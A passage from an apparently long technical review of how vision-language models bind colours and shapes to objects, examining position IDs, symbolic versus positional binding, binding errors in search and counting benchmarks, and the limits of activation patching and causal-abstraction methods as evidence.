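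The experiments do not test this explanation directly, and the task's design allows another. In the paper's formal description, each object has its own image and the images come in a sequence, so the model could still use "the second image" as an index. An object's image tokens can also hold both its colour and its shape from the start, whereas in text the model has to combine the two itself. Training on tokens that already combine colour and shape could make the model more likely to use the symbolic strategy even if objects never moved.

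Training with every shape fixed in the centre of its image would help separate these explanations. If the model still switched strategy, variation in location could not be the main cause. Later summaries of *Seeing to Generalize* are more cautious than the first preprint. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists "other encoder-level inductive biases" alongside translation invariance as causes, and another version attributes the change to translation invariance only "in part".

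### Controls for longer sequences

Images also expose the model to much longer sequences than lists of eight pairs do, which might be enough to improve its accuracy on long lists. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues inserted 100 meaningless tokens between neighbouring pairs in the text. Other tokens could not attend to this filler, so it only moved the pairs further apart. The table gives average accuracy on lists of more than eight objects, with standard errors:

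| Model | No filler training at the end | Filler training at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% (± 4.0) | 57.5% (± 6.8) |
| With image training | 69.5% (± 3.3) | 83.6% (± 2.1) |

Lengthening the text-only model's sequences with filler made its binding slightly more symbolic, though still mostly positional. Buzeta and colleagues conclude that images contribute something beyond sequence length, because training on images without filler gives better results than filler alone.

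But according to the appendix, image training started from the model that had already trained with filler. The 69.5% therefore reflects both kinds of training, and 57.5% is a fairer starting point than 37.2%. The gain is then 12 points, less than twice the combined standard error. The comparison between the two models that finished with filler training is stronger, with a gap of 26 points.

Even that gap may not come entirely from images. Before the image stage, the model also trained in text on a simpler task, naming the shape paired with a given colour or the colour paired with a given shape. A natural way to find the shape is to copy each colour onto the shape that follows it, which is also the first step of the symbolic strategy. The paper reports no model that had this extra training but no training on images, so the simpler task might account for part of the change.

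The filler also doesn't test the explanation based on varying location. It is always 100 tokens long, so the pairs begin at tokens 1, 103, 205 and so on, which is as regular as before. A random amount of filler would make the positions unpredictable without images. Buzeta and colleagues ask whether text with shifted positions could produce the same change.

### Differences between encoders and seeds

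The three encoders were ResNet-152, a convolutional network, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv3. ResNet and ViT were trained on labelled images, and DINOv3 on unlabelled ones. All three encoders led to symbolic binding, but the version varied. Judging by the attention links that mattered in each run, six of the final models searched for the item by colour and five by shape. All three successful ViT runs used shape. ResNet and DINOv3 each led to the colour version for three seeds and the shape version for the fourth.

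The published results also suggest that some models still partly used the positional strategy. In five of the six models that searched by colour, blocking attention from the question's colour to the same colour in the first list reduced accuracy by 66 to 97 points. This link is part of the positional strategy, because the most useful information the question's colour can copy from the earlier colour is the pair's position. The earlier colour comes before its shape, so it cannot carry information about the shape, and the question already contains the colour.

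In the same five runs, blocking this link had reduced performance by at most 21 points before the last stage of text training. That stage may therefore have restored part of the positional strategy alongside the symbolic one. The link stayed unimportant in only one of the six models, the one used in the paper to illustrate the colour version. Buzeta and colleagues say the symbolic strategy persists after the return to text, which fits the patching results, but they do not discuss this link.

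### The shift in large pretrained models

Buzeta and colleagues applied the same patching method to the Qwen models, using the code and tasks of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. At the layer where patching had the most effect, they divided the strength of the symbolic signal by the strength of the positional signal. The last column shows the change in accuracy on the harder retrieval task, calculated from the averages above.

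| Generation | Ratio in language model | Ratio in vision-language model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.383 | 1.499 | +0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 | +5.4 points |
| Qwen3 | 1.819 | 2.463 | +15.3 points |

The ratio rises in every pair, and the pair with the largest rise also has the largest gain in accuracy. However, Qwen2's ratio rises almost twice as much as Qwen2.5's, while Qwen2's accuracy hardly changes. With only three pairs and no error estimates for the ratios, this is weak evidence that the shift explains the gains. Another summary of *Seeing to Generalize* reports a similar shift in a fourth family, InternLM 3.

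The ratios also show that the language models were mainly symbolic before any training on images. They are closer to the mixtures that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found than to the purely positional small model, perhaps because ordinary text is much less regular than lists of word pairs. In these models, training on images changes the balance between two existing mechanisms.

Probing also showed the binding signature in these models. In all three generations, colours were easier to read at the shape words in the vision-language model than in the language model. Buzeta and colleagues did not trace the attention links in these models because it required too much computation, so this evidence is correlational.

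Training on images does not consistently improve language models. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that more studies have found harm to text-only performance than benefit. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) kept training text fixed at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same, though models trained with images did better on some text-only questions. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared training with images and training with padding, and also found nearly equal averages, with gains from images in coding, commonsense and general understanding.

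Results on how image training affects spatial reasoning in text are mixed. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) found that the kind of image training used for Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did not make the language backbone meaningfully better at text tasks that benefit from visualisation. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that removing a vision-language direction from a model's activations harmed performance on text-only navigation tasks but not on logic tasks. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could use such a direction without performing better than its language-only counterpart. Neither finding concerns the retrieval of bound words.

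### Two meanings of "positional" and "symbolic"

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta and colleagues treat positional binding as a fragile shortcut, while Assouel and colleagues present position IDs as an abstract way to bind the features of objects. The two papers use "position" differently. For Buzeta and colleagues, it means a pair's place in the sequence of text tokens. A position ID refers to an object's place in an image, usually relative to other objects.

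The two papers also use "symbolic" in nearly opposite ways. Assouel and colleagues call position IDs symbolic because they don't depend on content, just as a program variable can hold any value. Buzeta and colleagues use the word for matching by content, such as finding "green" with "green". By the first definition, the small model's "second pair" would also count as a symbol. This symbol works much like the ordering IDs found in text-only models, and it fails on long lists because the model learned only a few of the symbol's values.

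Within one image, "green" and "triangle" share the green triangle's location, so that location can serve as their index even though it changes from image to image and doesn't help predict which item goes with the triangle. The argument that location is useless in images therefore does not apply to position IDs.

A model can match words by content in a long text and find objects by location in an image. The Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL families show evidence of both methods. The patching experiments in *Seeing to Generalize* used only text inputs, so they do not show which method the small model used when the objects appeared in images.

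## Whether faulty position IDs explain binding errors

Most experiments on position IDs used scenes that the models could describe correctly. If a model depends on these IDs to keep objects apart, faulty IDs should also explain some of its binding errors. Assouel and colleagues conclude that they do, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that faulty IDs cause some of the errors in one kind of task.

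### Errors when objects share features

Before anyone had reported position IDs, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) argued in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that the binding problem explains several puzzling weaknesses of these models. The idea comes from psychology. People who can't attend to each object in turn sometimes see an "illusory conjunction", such as a red square in a display of a green square and a red circle. Similarly, if a model represents all the objects at once with the same set of features, objects that share features should interfere with one another.

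GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were tested on visual search tasks. In one, the model had to detect a green circle among 4 to 50 red circles. Colour alone gives the answer, and all four models were always right. In another, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so the model had to find "green" and "L" in the same object. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number of objects grew.

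The models counted up to five objects accurately, but did much worse from six onwards. Their accuracy also depended on feature entropy, or how varied the features in a scene are. They counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. Identical objects have no differing colours or shapes to swap, so the poor counting in those scenes is evidence about keeping similar objects apart, which binding requires, and not about mixing features.

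In a more direct test, Campbell and colleagues asked the models to list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects, and counted the "feature triplets" in each scene. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixed up their features might report a yellow X. Scenes with more triplets led to more errors. But they measured error by the edit distance between the model's list and the correct one, which also rises when a model leaves out an object, so the results do not show how many errors came from mixing up features.

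GPT-4V listed all the objects' features correctly in 85% of cases when a puzzle showed three pairs of objects in one image, and in every case when each pair had its own image.

### How newer models do

The best models of 2026 no longer fail the search task at these sizes. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini were right about half the time, which is chance, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. Both newer models were also nearly perfect at counting one to four Ts among up to 32 letters. GPT-5.5 wrote about five more reasoning tokens for every letter added to a display that contained the target, as if it were checking letters one by one. Claude Opus 4.8 was just as accurate but wrote only about five tokens in total.

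Smaller models still have trouble. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,250 people with three light models from Google on displays of up to 256 objects. When the target shared its features with several kinds of distractors, the models' error rates reached 40% to 50% in the largest displays. When asked to find a solid yellow square among blue squares, yellow circles and blue circles, the models tended to answer "present", as a system would if it had only a list of the features in the display. But in three-dimensional scenes where some distractors were textured yellow cubes, they mostly answered "absent", which a feature list would not predict.

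Leading models still differ widely in how well they count. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest number of black dots, again identical apart from their positions, that each model could count exactly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 3 for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the best model was right only 52% of the time.

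*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of binding errors in newer models. It asks models questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?" about 524 images with groups of three to six objects of the same kind. It counts an answer as misbinding if it is wrong for the object asked about but right for another in the group. This happened on 5.8% of all questions for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 9.3% for Qwen3-VL-Plus, 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

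In the seven models, between 77% and 85% of these wrong answers belonged to an object directly next to the right one. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that neighbours compete. However, most groups had only three members, so about 60% of wrong answers would come from a neighbour even if each came from a random other member of the group. Some questions also asked for the colour of the car to the right of the red car, and a model that merely repeated "red" would be counted as naming a neighbour. Errors therefore seem to favour neighbours by a moderate margin.

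None of these newer tests repeats the triplet experiment, so it is unclear how much shared features still hurt the best models' descriptions of a scene.

### A weaker position signal

Assouel and colleagues looked for the internal cause of such errors with their caption task, in which the model must name the one object the caption leaves out. Their low-entropy scenes contained every combination of a few colours and shapes, such as a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. In the high-entropy scenes, no two objects shared a colour or a shape. The researchers made both kinds of scene with four objects and with nine.

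A careful reader could work out the missing object in a low-entropy scene from the caption alone, because it is the only combination the caption does not mention. The models still did much worse on these scenes than on high-entropy ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 51.2% on low-entropy scenes, compared with 89.9% on high-entropy scenes.

Assouel and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis to measure how closely activations followed the objects' positions. In low-entropy scenes, the match was weaker both in the caption, where the ID retrieval heads act, and at the last token, where the ID selection heads act. The position signal was therefore weaker in the same scenes where accuracy was lower.

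This evidence is correlational, and it does not show what was wrong with the index. The index may have indicated no position clearly, or it may have clearly indicated the wrong object. Either would lower the score, because the analysis compares the activations with the position of the correct object. Comparing the activations with the position of the object the model named would distinguish the two cases.

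### Inserting IDs from easier scenes

Assouel and colleagues report the causal test in an appendix. For each position in the grid, they averaged the outputs of the ID selection heads over high-entropy trials that the model had answered correctly, then inserted these averages at the same heads during low-entropy trials. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how much of the accuracy gap between high-entropy and low-entropy scenes the intervention closed.

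| Model | High entropy | Low entropy | Low entropy with patch | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 29% |

The patch helped all four models, so at least some errors must arise at or before the point where the model selects a position. But at least half of the gap remained in every model, so the table supports the claim by Assouel and colleagues that binding errors "can be traced directly to failures in these mechanisms" only for some errors.

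Faulty position IDs may still explain the remaining gap. The patch changed only some of the heads, and others could still have carried the wrong position to the last token. An average over many trials may also be a poor substitute for the ID the model would normally compute.

The gain also has more than one possible explanation. The patch presumably helps by inserting the ID for the missing object's position, which directs the model to that position. This would correct an error whatever had caused the model to choose the wrong position, including a failure to match the caption's words with the right objects. Assouel and colleagues suggest specifically that IDs from high-entropy scenes are more precise. Testing that would require a second patch with averages from low-entropy trials that the model had answered correctly. If those worked equally well, the benefit would come from supplying the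 right position rather than a more precise ID. The appendix does not report this comparison, or one using the ID for a wrong position.

### Overlapping codes and misdirected attention

Position IDs have no content, but shared colours and shapes still disturb them, probably because the ID retrieval heads have to use content, such as the words "red square", to find the ID.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* provides evidence that objects with a shared feature have overlapping codes. The researchers showed models a single coloured letter in each of 81 places and averaged the activations over them. They compared the results with two predictions. If every combination of colour and shape had its own code, a red L would be no more similar to a red T than to a green T. If the codes were built from shared parts, the red L would resemble both the red T and the green L. The second prediction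 fitted better in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (a correlation of 0.93 against 0.63), LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma-3-12B (0.62 against 0.46).

A simple calculation shows how this overlap could weaken an index. Suppose a head gives each object a weight that depends on how many of its features match the description:

weight ∝ e^(number of matching features)

In a scene with a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, the description "red square" gives the red square 53% of the weight. The red circle and the blue square get 20% each, and the blue circle gets 7%. The head would then retrieve a mixture of all four positions, with only a slight majority from the right one. If the other three objects shared nothing with the red square, its weight would be 71%. Real heads may be much more selective than this invented one, but shared features would still reduce the weight on the right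 object.

The effect grows with the number of objects. With 50 objects, including the target and about 33 others that share one feature with it, the same rule gives the target less than 7% of the weight and the partial matches almost 80%.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention showed a similar tendency. The researchers made search images with one target and 49 distractors, a third of which shared the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. Distractors that shared a feature with the target received more attention than those that shared none.

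The paper concludes that this interference causes binding errors, but the experiment is correlational. Any sensible search method would give more attention to objects that partly match the target, even when it reaches the right answer. The evidence would be stronger if attention to these distractors were higher when the model is wrong, or if reducing that attention corrected errors. The measurement also averages over all of the model's attention, so it cannot show whether the distractors interfere while the model looks for a position or later, while it reads the features at that position.

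### Pointing to one object at a time

People avoid illusory conjunctions by attending to objects one after another. Molmo-7B, an open vision-language model whose training included pointing, does something similar when it counts. It writes each object's horizontal and vertical coordinates in turn, then gives the total.

This training did not directly teach the model where to attend, yet its attention moved from object to object along with the text. In layer 19, the centre of attention was closest to the coordinates the model was writing. When the researchers replaced one object's attention map with another's, the model became more likely to write the other object's coordinates, and this effect also peaked in layer 19. They call the responsible heads "search heads".

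Swapping the maps also showed how the search keeps track of its progress. Suppose the model normally points to objects 1 to 8 in order. When it should have pointed to object 3 but received the map for object 6, it pointed to object 6 and continued with object 7, skipping the objects in between. When it had reached object 6 but received the map for object 3, it pointed to object 3 again, then went on to object 6 without repeating objects 4 and 5. So the model does not just move on from the last object but also keeps some record of how far along its route it has come, much like the record that Gandikota and colleagues found at the commas in Qwen3-VL's lists.

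Qwen2.5-VL-7B also has search heads. When the researchers stopped even a few of them from attending to the image, accuracy fell sharply, while doing the same to random heads made little difference. The comparison with random heads makes this result more convincing than the earlier counting experiment in which Assouel and colleagues switched off heads.

The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to count coloured shapes in images with at most 10 objects. One learned to give only the total, and the other learned to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour first. Both did well within that range. On images with 11 to 15 objects, the version that listed each object still counted well, while the accuracy of the version that gave only the total fell to 0%.

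The 0% is weak evidence of a binding failure, because the direct version was fine-tuned only on answers up to 10 and may have learned not to give higher ones. The pointing version numbers its objects as it writes, so it can take the total from the last number. But the model did worse when the researchers replaced the coordinates with dots and kept the numbering and descriptions, and also when it wrote each description before the coordinates. Numbering alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit, and it seems to matter that the model writes a location before it has to read the features there. In that respect, the coordinates work like a position ID that the model writes down.

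A search task avoids the problem of unfamiliar answers, because the model only has to say whether a target is present. The models trained on images with one target among 50 objects and were then tested on images with up to 50 targets. More targets should make the task easier. The pointing version did well on these images but the direct version did not, so the direct version had probably learned some regularity of the training images instead of learning to search. After learning to point, the model also attended much less to the distractors.

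Pointing seems to need training. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did very badly when the prompt asked it to count by pointing. Jia and colleagues gave nine models without special training a tool that draws a numbered tag wherever the model chooses and then shows it the tagged image. On photographs with 2 to 10 objects, four models improved, but only one of the gains was clearly more than chance. On images of dots, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 18%. It placed its tags imprecisely and missed 79% of the objects across the dot images and the more crowded photographs combined. Even the fine-tuned versions struggled with photographs, although pointing still helped them count larger numbers of objects.

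Better results from pointing are compatible with several causes of the original errors, because writing coordinates gives the model an explicit position, narrows its attention to one object and adds steps in which to compute an answer.

### Where an error could arise

Suppose an image contains a red square and a blue circle, and the model calls the square blue. It may have retrieved the circle's position ID and then correctly read the colour at that position. It may have retrieved the square's ID but picked up some of the circle's colour while reading the features. Or the vision encoder may have failed to separate the two objects' features, so that the square's image tokens never clearly encoded "red".

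These explanations predict different results on trials that the model gets wrong:

| Explanation | Position at the last token | Colour in the square's image tokens | Change that should correct the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong index | The circle's | Red | Inserting the square's position ID |
| Leaking features | The square's | Red | Blocking attention to other objects while the model reads the colour |
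| Objects not separated | The square's | Unclear or blue | Replacing the square's image tokens with tokens from a clearer image |

The patch from high-entropy scenes is the best evidence that a wrong position index causes binding errors, and it accounts for some of the errors in four models. Two findings from other tasks also support this explanation. In LLaVA and LLaMA, the locations that Kang and colleagues read from the object words were less accurate when the answer was wrong, and Cui and colleagues corrected some errors by adding order directions to the image tokens. A blurred position index would also explain why wrong answers tend to come from neighbours, as they do in long lists of text. But leakage between the features of neighbouring objects could explain this equally well.

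There is considerable evidence against the idea that encoders generally fail to separate objects, at least in simple scenes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define the binding information in a representation Z as

B = H(O) − H(O | Z)

O is the list of objects in the scene, each with its combination of features, and H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of the images show a red square and a blue circle, and the other half show a blue square and a red circle. An observer who hasn't seen the image has one bit of uncertainty about O. Every image contains red, blue, a square and a circle, so a list of these features doesn't reduce the uncertainty and has B = 0. A representation that binds each color to its shape removes the uncertainty and has B = 1.

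Huang and colleagues estimated B with probes on several vision encoders. The single vector that summarises the image contained less than half of the available binding information, but the patch tokens together contained almost all of it. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found the same in crowded scenes. A probe that received only the target's patches was right on 99.3% of their paired images of coloured shapes. Another probe, which learned which patches to use, lost only about 3 points of accuracy as the number of distractors rose from 10–19 to 40 or more.

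Counting studies suggest something similar. According to the review in *GeoScope* (2026), a linear probe can read the number of objects from early layers of the vision encoder, while counting performance varies with the language model.

The encoder may still cause errors in a particular model or image. Information that a trained probe can extract may be hard for the language backbone to use, and some of it may disappear when the model merges patches into image tokens. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found low accuracy on photographs, even with the right patches, but they attribute much of it to unreliable labels and objects with several colours.

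Leaking features have been tested least directly. The attention to similar distractors would cause a leak if it occurred while the model was reading features, but a wrong index if it occurred while the model was looking for a position. Campbell and colleagues' success with separate images does not locate the fault either, because removing the other objects prevents all three kinds of error.

The type of wrong answer could help show whether faulty position IDs cause binding errors. If the model uses the same index for colour and shape, a wrong index should make it correctly name another object in the scene, while leaking features should produce mixtures such as the yellow X. The low-entropy scenes can't be used to tell these errors apart because they contain every combination of their colours and shapes, so any mixture is also an object in the scene. Questions in *InstaBind-Lite* ask for only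 one feature at a time. Scenes with feature triplets are better suited because they lack some combinations. An experimenter could sort the errors on these scenes into objects that are present and mixtures, then check which position the last token held for each error.

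## What patching and steering can prove about an identifier

If changing a vector changes a model's answer, then the vector can influence that answer. To count as an identifier, it has to meet at least four conditions:

1. Swapping the vector between two objects changes which features the model assigns to each object, but not the features themselves. If a red square and a blue circle swap vectors and the model then calls the square green, or no longer recognises a square, the swap has altered or damaged content.
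2. The vector works on objects that played no part in estimating it.
3. The model uses the vector in ordinary runs, when nobody intervenes.
4. Random vectors of the same size, added in the same place, do not have the same effect.

A label, a rank and a location could all meet these conditions, so they do not settle what an identifier encodes.

The third condition is the hardest to test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, distinguishes removing a component, which tests whether a behaviour needs it, from patching the component into a run that lacks the relevant information, which tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Swapping identifiers is closer to the second test, and a swap can redirect an answer even if the model normally finds it another way.

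*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets related requirements for representations in general. A representation has to carry information about something, the system has to use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. The last requirement matters for binding errors. If a vector means "the object on the right", the model should sometimes compute it for an object on the left and then report the wrong colour.

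### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can put a model into a state that no input would produce. Suppose natural activations consist of two numbers and have a length of at most 1. Taking the first number from (0.9, 0) and the second from (0, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which has a length of about 1.27. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that for most shapes the set of natural activations could have, patching single coordinates must eventually produce activations outside that set. The later layers did not learn to handle these activations, so their response may reveal little about ordinary runs.

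Steering with spatial IDs carried this risk because the added vectors were several times as long as the activations. The library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a check that flags patched activations far from the natural average. It labels them harmless if the patch had less than a tenth of the original effect, and pernicious otherwise. But the check would also label a genuine index pernicious if its strength were exaggerated, so that label is only grounds for suspicion.

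### The debate about dormant pathways

A patch can also work through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes three hidden values from an input x:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the signal. The value h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The value h₂ could change the output but is dormant because it is always zero.

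Suppose an experimenter patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. Because h₁ differs between the runs, the patch also activates h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The direction therefore seems to store x, although neither h₁ nor h₂ normally contributes to the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Small. The model read that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave someone milk, and it had to name the recipient. It finds the answer, "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction so that patching along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. They did this in the residual stream and in one layer's feed-forward network, which earlier work had found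 unimportant for the task.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Patch | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

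In the feed-forward network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that the task's main attention heads do not read made little difference.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects genuine directions. In the tiny network, patching along h₃ alone changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. If the experimenter first removes the part of this direction that cannot affect the output, patching raises the output only to 1.8, 20% of the full change. Yet Makelov and colleagues regard h₃ as the direction that genuinely carries the signal. They acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because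 rotating the hidden values would exchange the directions' roles, but argue that it is more meaningful in real models, where feed-forward networks and attention heads have different functions.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in the feed-forward network changed only 4.2% of the answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction can mean very little, because if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects matter because several components often share a signal, and three components with effects of this size would reverse the answer. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which is good evidence that an effective direction need not reflect anything the layer has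 learned.

The two groups agree more about where to look. Wu and colleagues also found the name's position in the residual stream, where their patch succeeded in about 70% of cases, but they found little sign of it in the feed-forward network. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream because everything earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind patching, including the assumption that the patch does not activate a dormant circuit.

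Most experiments on binding in vision-language models are less prone to this problem because they copy whole activations or add mean-difference vectors instead of training a direction to produce a particular answer. In the tiny network, the mean difference between runs with x = 5 and x = 1 is (4, 0, 4). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (5, 0, 5), which is a natural activation, and h₂ stays at zero. The problem becomes more likely when experimenters scale the difference up or change only some of the tokens that carry it.

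### Tuned strengths, backups and selected items

Testing a useless vector at many strengths makes it more likely to produce the predicted answer by chance. Suppose it does so 10% of the time at any one strength. If an experimenter tries 15 strengths on each item and counts any success, the expected rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, provided the attempts are independent. Neighbouring strengths usually give similar results, so the real rate would be lower, though still above 10%. The experimenter should therefore test random vectors at the same number of strengths. It is better still to choose the strength on separate items, or to keep it at the size of the natural difference.

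Backup mechanisms can have the opposite effect and hide a component that matters. Suppose one attention head normally adds 4 to the logit for "blue", and a second head adds 4 only when the first is inactive. Removing the first head leaves the logit the same, although the model was using that head. Makelov and colleagues note that such backups make patching prone to false negatives. Removing both heads would reveal the effect, but the experimenter has to know about the second head.

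Testing only items that a model gets right can make noise look like a successful intervention. Suppose a model reliably answers 20 of 100 two-choice questions correctly and answers the other 80 at random. It gets 60 right, 40 of them by luck. A patch that only randomizes those 80 answers again will reverse about 20 of the 60 correct answers, an apparent success rate of 33%. Across all 100 questions, about 20 wrong answers would also become right, so accuracy would stay at about 60%.

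In one test, Cui and colleagues removed the vision encoder's order information and patched only the questions that the model still answered correctly. Many of those answers could have been guesses. A random-patch control on the same questions would show how many reversals to expect from noise.

Selecting correct answers also leaves open whether the index works on the items the model gets wrong.

### Causal abstraction and linear maps

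Many patching experiments rest on a theory called causal abstraction. Under this theory, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network. An alignment map specifies which part of the network corresponds to which variable. Research on binding usually assumes that this map is linear, so that an index is a direction or subspace.

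Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm for the task it solves. One assumption is that different inputs have different activations at every layer. A powerful enough map can then use the activation to identify the input and choose a new activation that makes the network give the required answer.

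In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the maps worked even on networks that could not do the task, which goes further than their theorem. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task in 100% of interventions. Linear maps came close only in a fully trained model, and their success rose roughly with the model's performance. This makes the linear restriction look sensible, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify it. The non-linear map also did badly on names that were not in its training data, so testing on unseen items can expose some contrived maps.

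Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and are willing to say that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system does in new situations. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging whether the items in each pair are the same should be able to do this with arrows too. By this standard, an identifier is more convincing if it works for new objects and in other tasks.

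Testing on new items from the same task may not be enough, however, even with a linear map. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a trained map can link a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. In Pythia-1B, they found a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Gender does not affect verb number in English, yet the intervention had a strong effect on test sentences not used to train the map.

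A more plausible-looking case is a patch in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to control whether the model carried a one when adding two-digit numbers. It could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But removing the two dimensions that the map had found left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12% after removing random dimensions. The model's accuracy apparently did not depend on the two dimensions, though a backup mechanism might have compensated.

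A similar map could make an object's shape appear to determine its location in an image. Mean-difference vectors are less vulnerable because no training procedure searches for such links. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect match between network and algorithm does not by itself reveal where the network represents each variable. A vision-language model could represent a variable on an object's own tokens, in the background or on a word.

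### How the vision-language experiments compare

The table applies the four conditions to the main candidates for an index. It leaves out the image-trained models that Buzeta and colleagues studied, because those models mainly matched words by content.

| Index | Swap leaves content alone | Works for unseen objects | Used in ordinary runs | Differs from random controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding IDs in the Shapes task (Saravanan and colleagues) | Yes; a matching swap of the items restored the answers | Yes | Indirect evidence: a change of natural size worked | Yes; random vectors had no effect |
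| Position IDs (Assouel and colleagues) | Yes in the key swaps, but a reproduction failed | Partly; IDs worked in another task | Unclear; a reproduction did not confirm the removal test | No random-vector control reported |
| Panel positions (Gandikota and colleagues) | Yes; the answers separated position from content | Tested on new image pairs | Indirect evidence: activations from ordinary runs worked | Yes, compared with random heads |
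| Spatial IDs (Kang and colleagues; Wang and Xu) | Unclear; large changes may damage content | Yes; IDs from synthetic images worked on photographs | Weak evidence: changes of natural size had little effect | Yes, but noise also reversed many answers |
| Order from the vision encoder (Cui and colleagues) | Yes; the squares kept their colours | Probes worked on new images | Good evidence: removing the order usually lowered accuracy | Yes for amplification, though weakly in Gemma |
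| Grounding IDs (Hasani and colleagues) | Not isolated; the patch moved whole objects | No vector to transfer | Indirect evidence: activations from ordinary runs worked | No vector to compare |

The Shapes experiment comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but it doesn't test whether the model needs the index. In a text task, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt made a model's answers fall to chance by replacing two people's IDs with the midpoint of the two IDs. An experimenter could do the same with two objects in an image and compare the effect with that of random changes of equal size. If the model still recognised both objects but matched items to them only at chance, this would be strong evidence that it normally relies on the index. If it still answered correctly, the experimenter would have to check for a backup mechanism before concluding that the index was unused.
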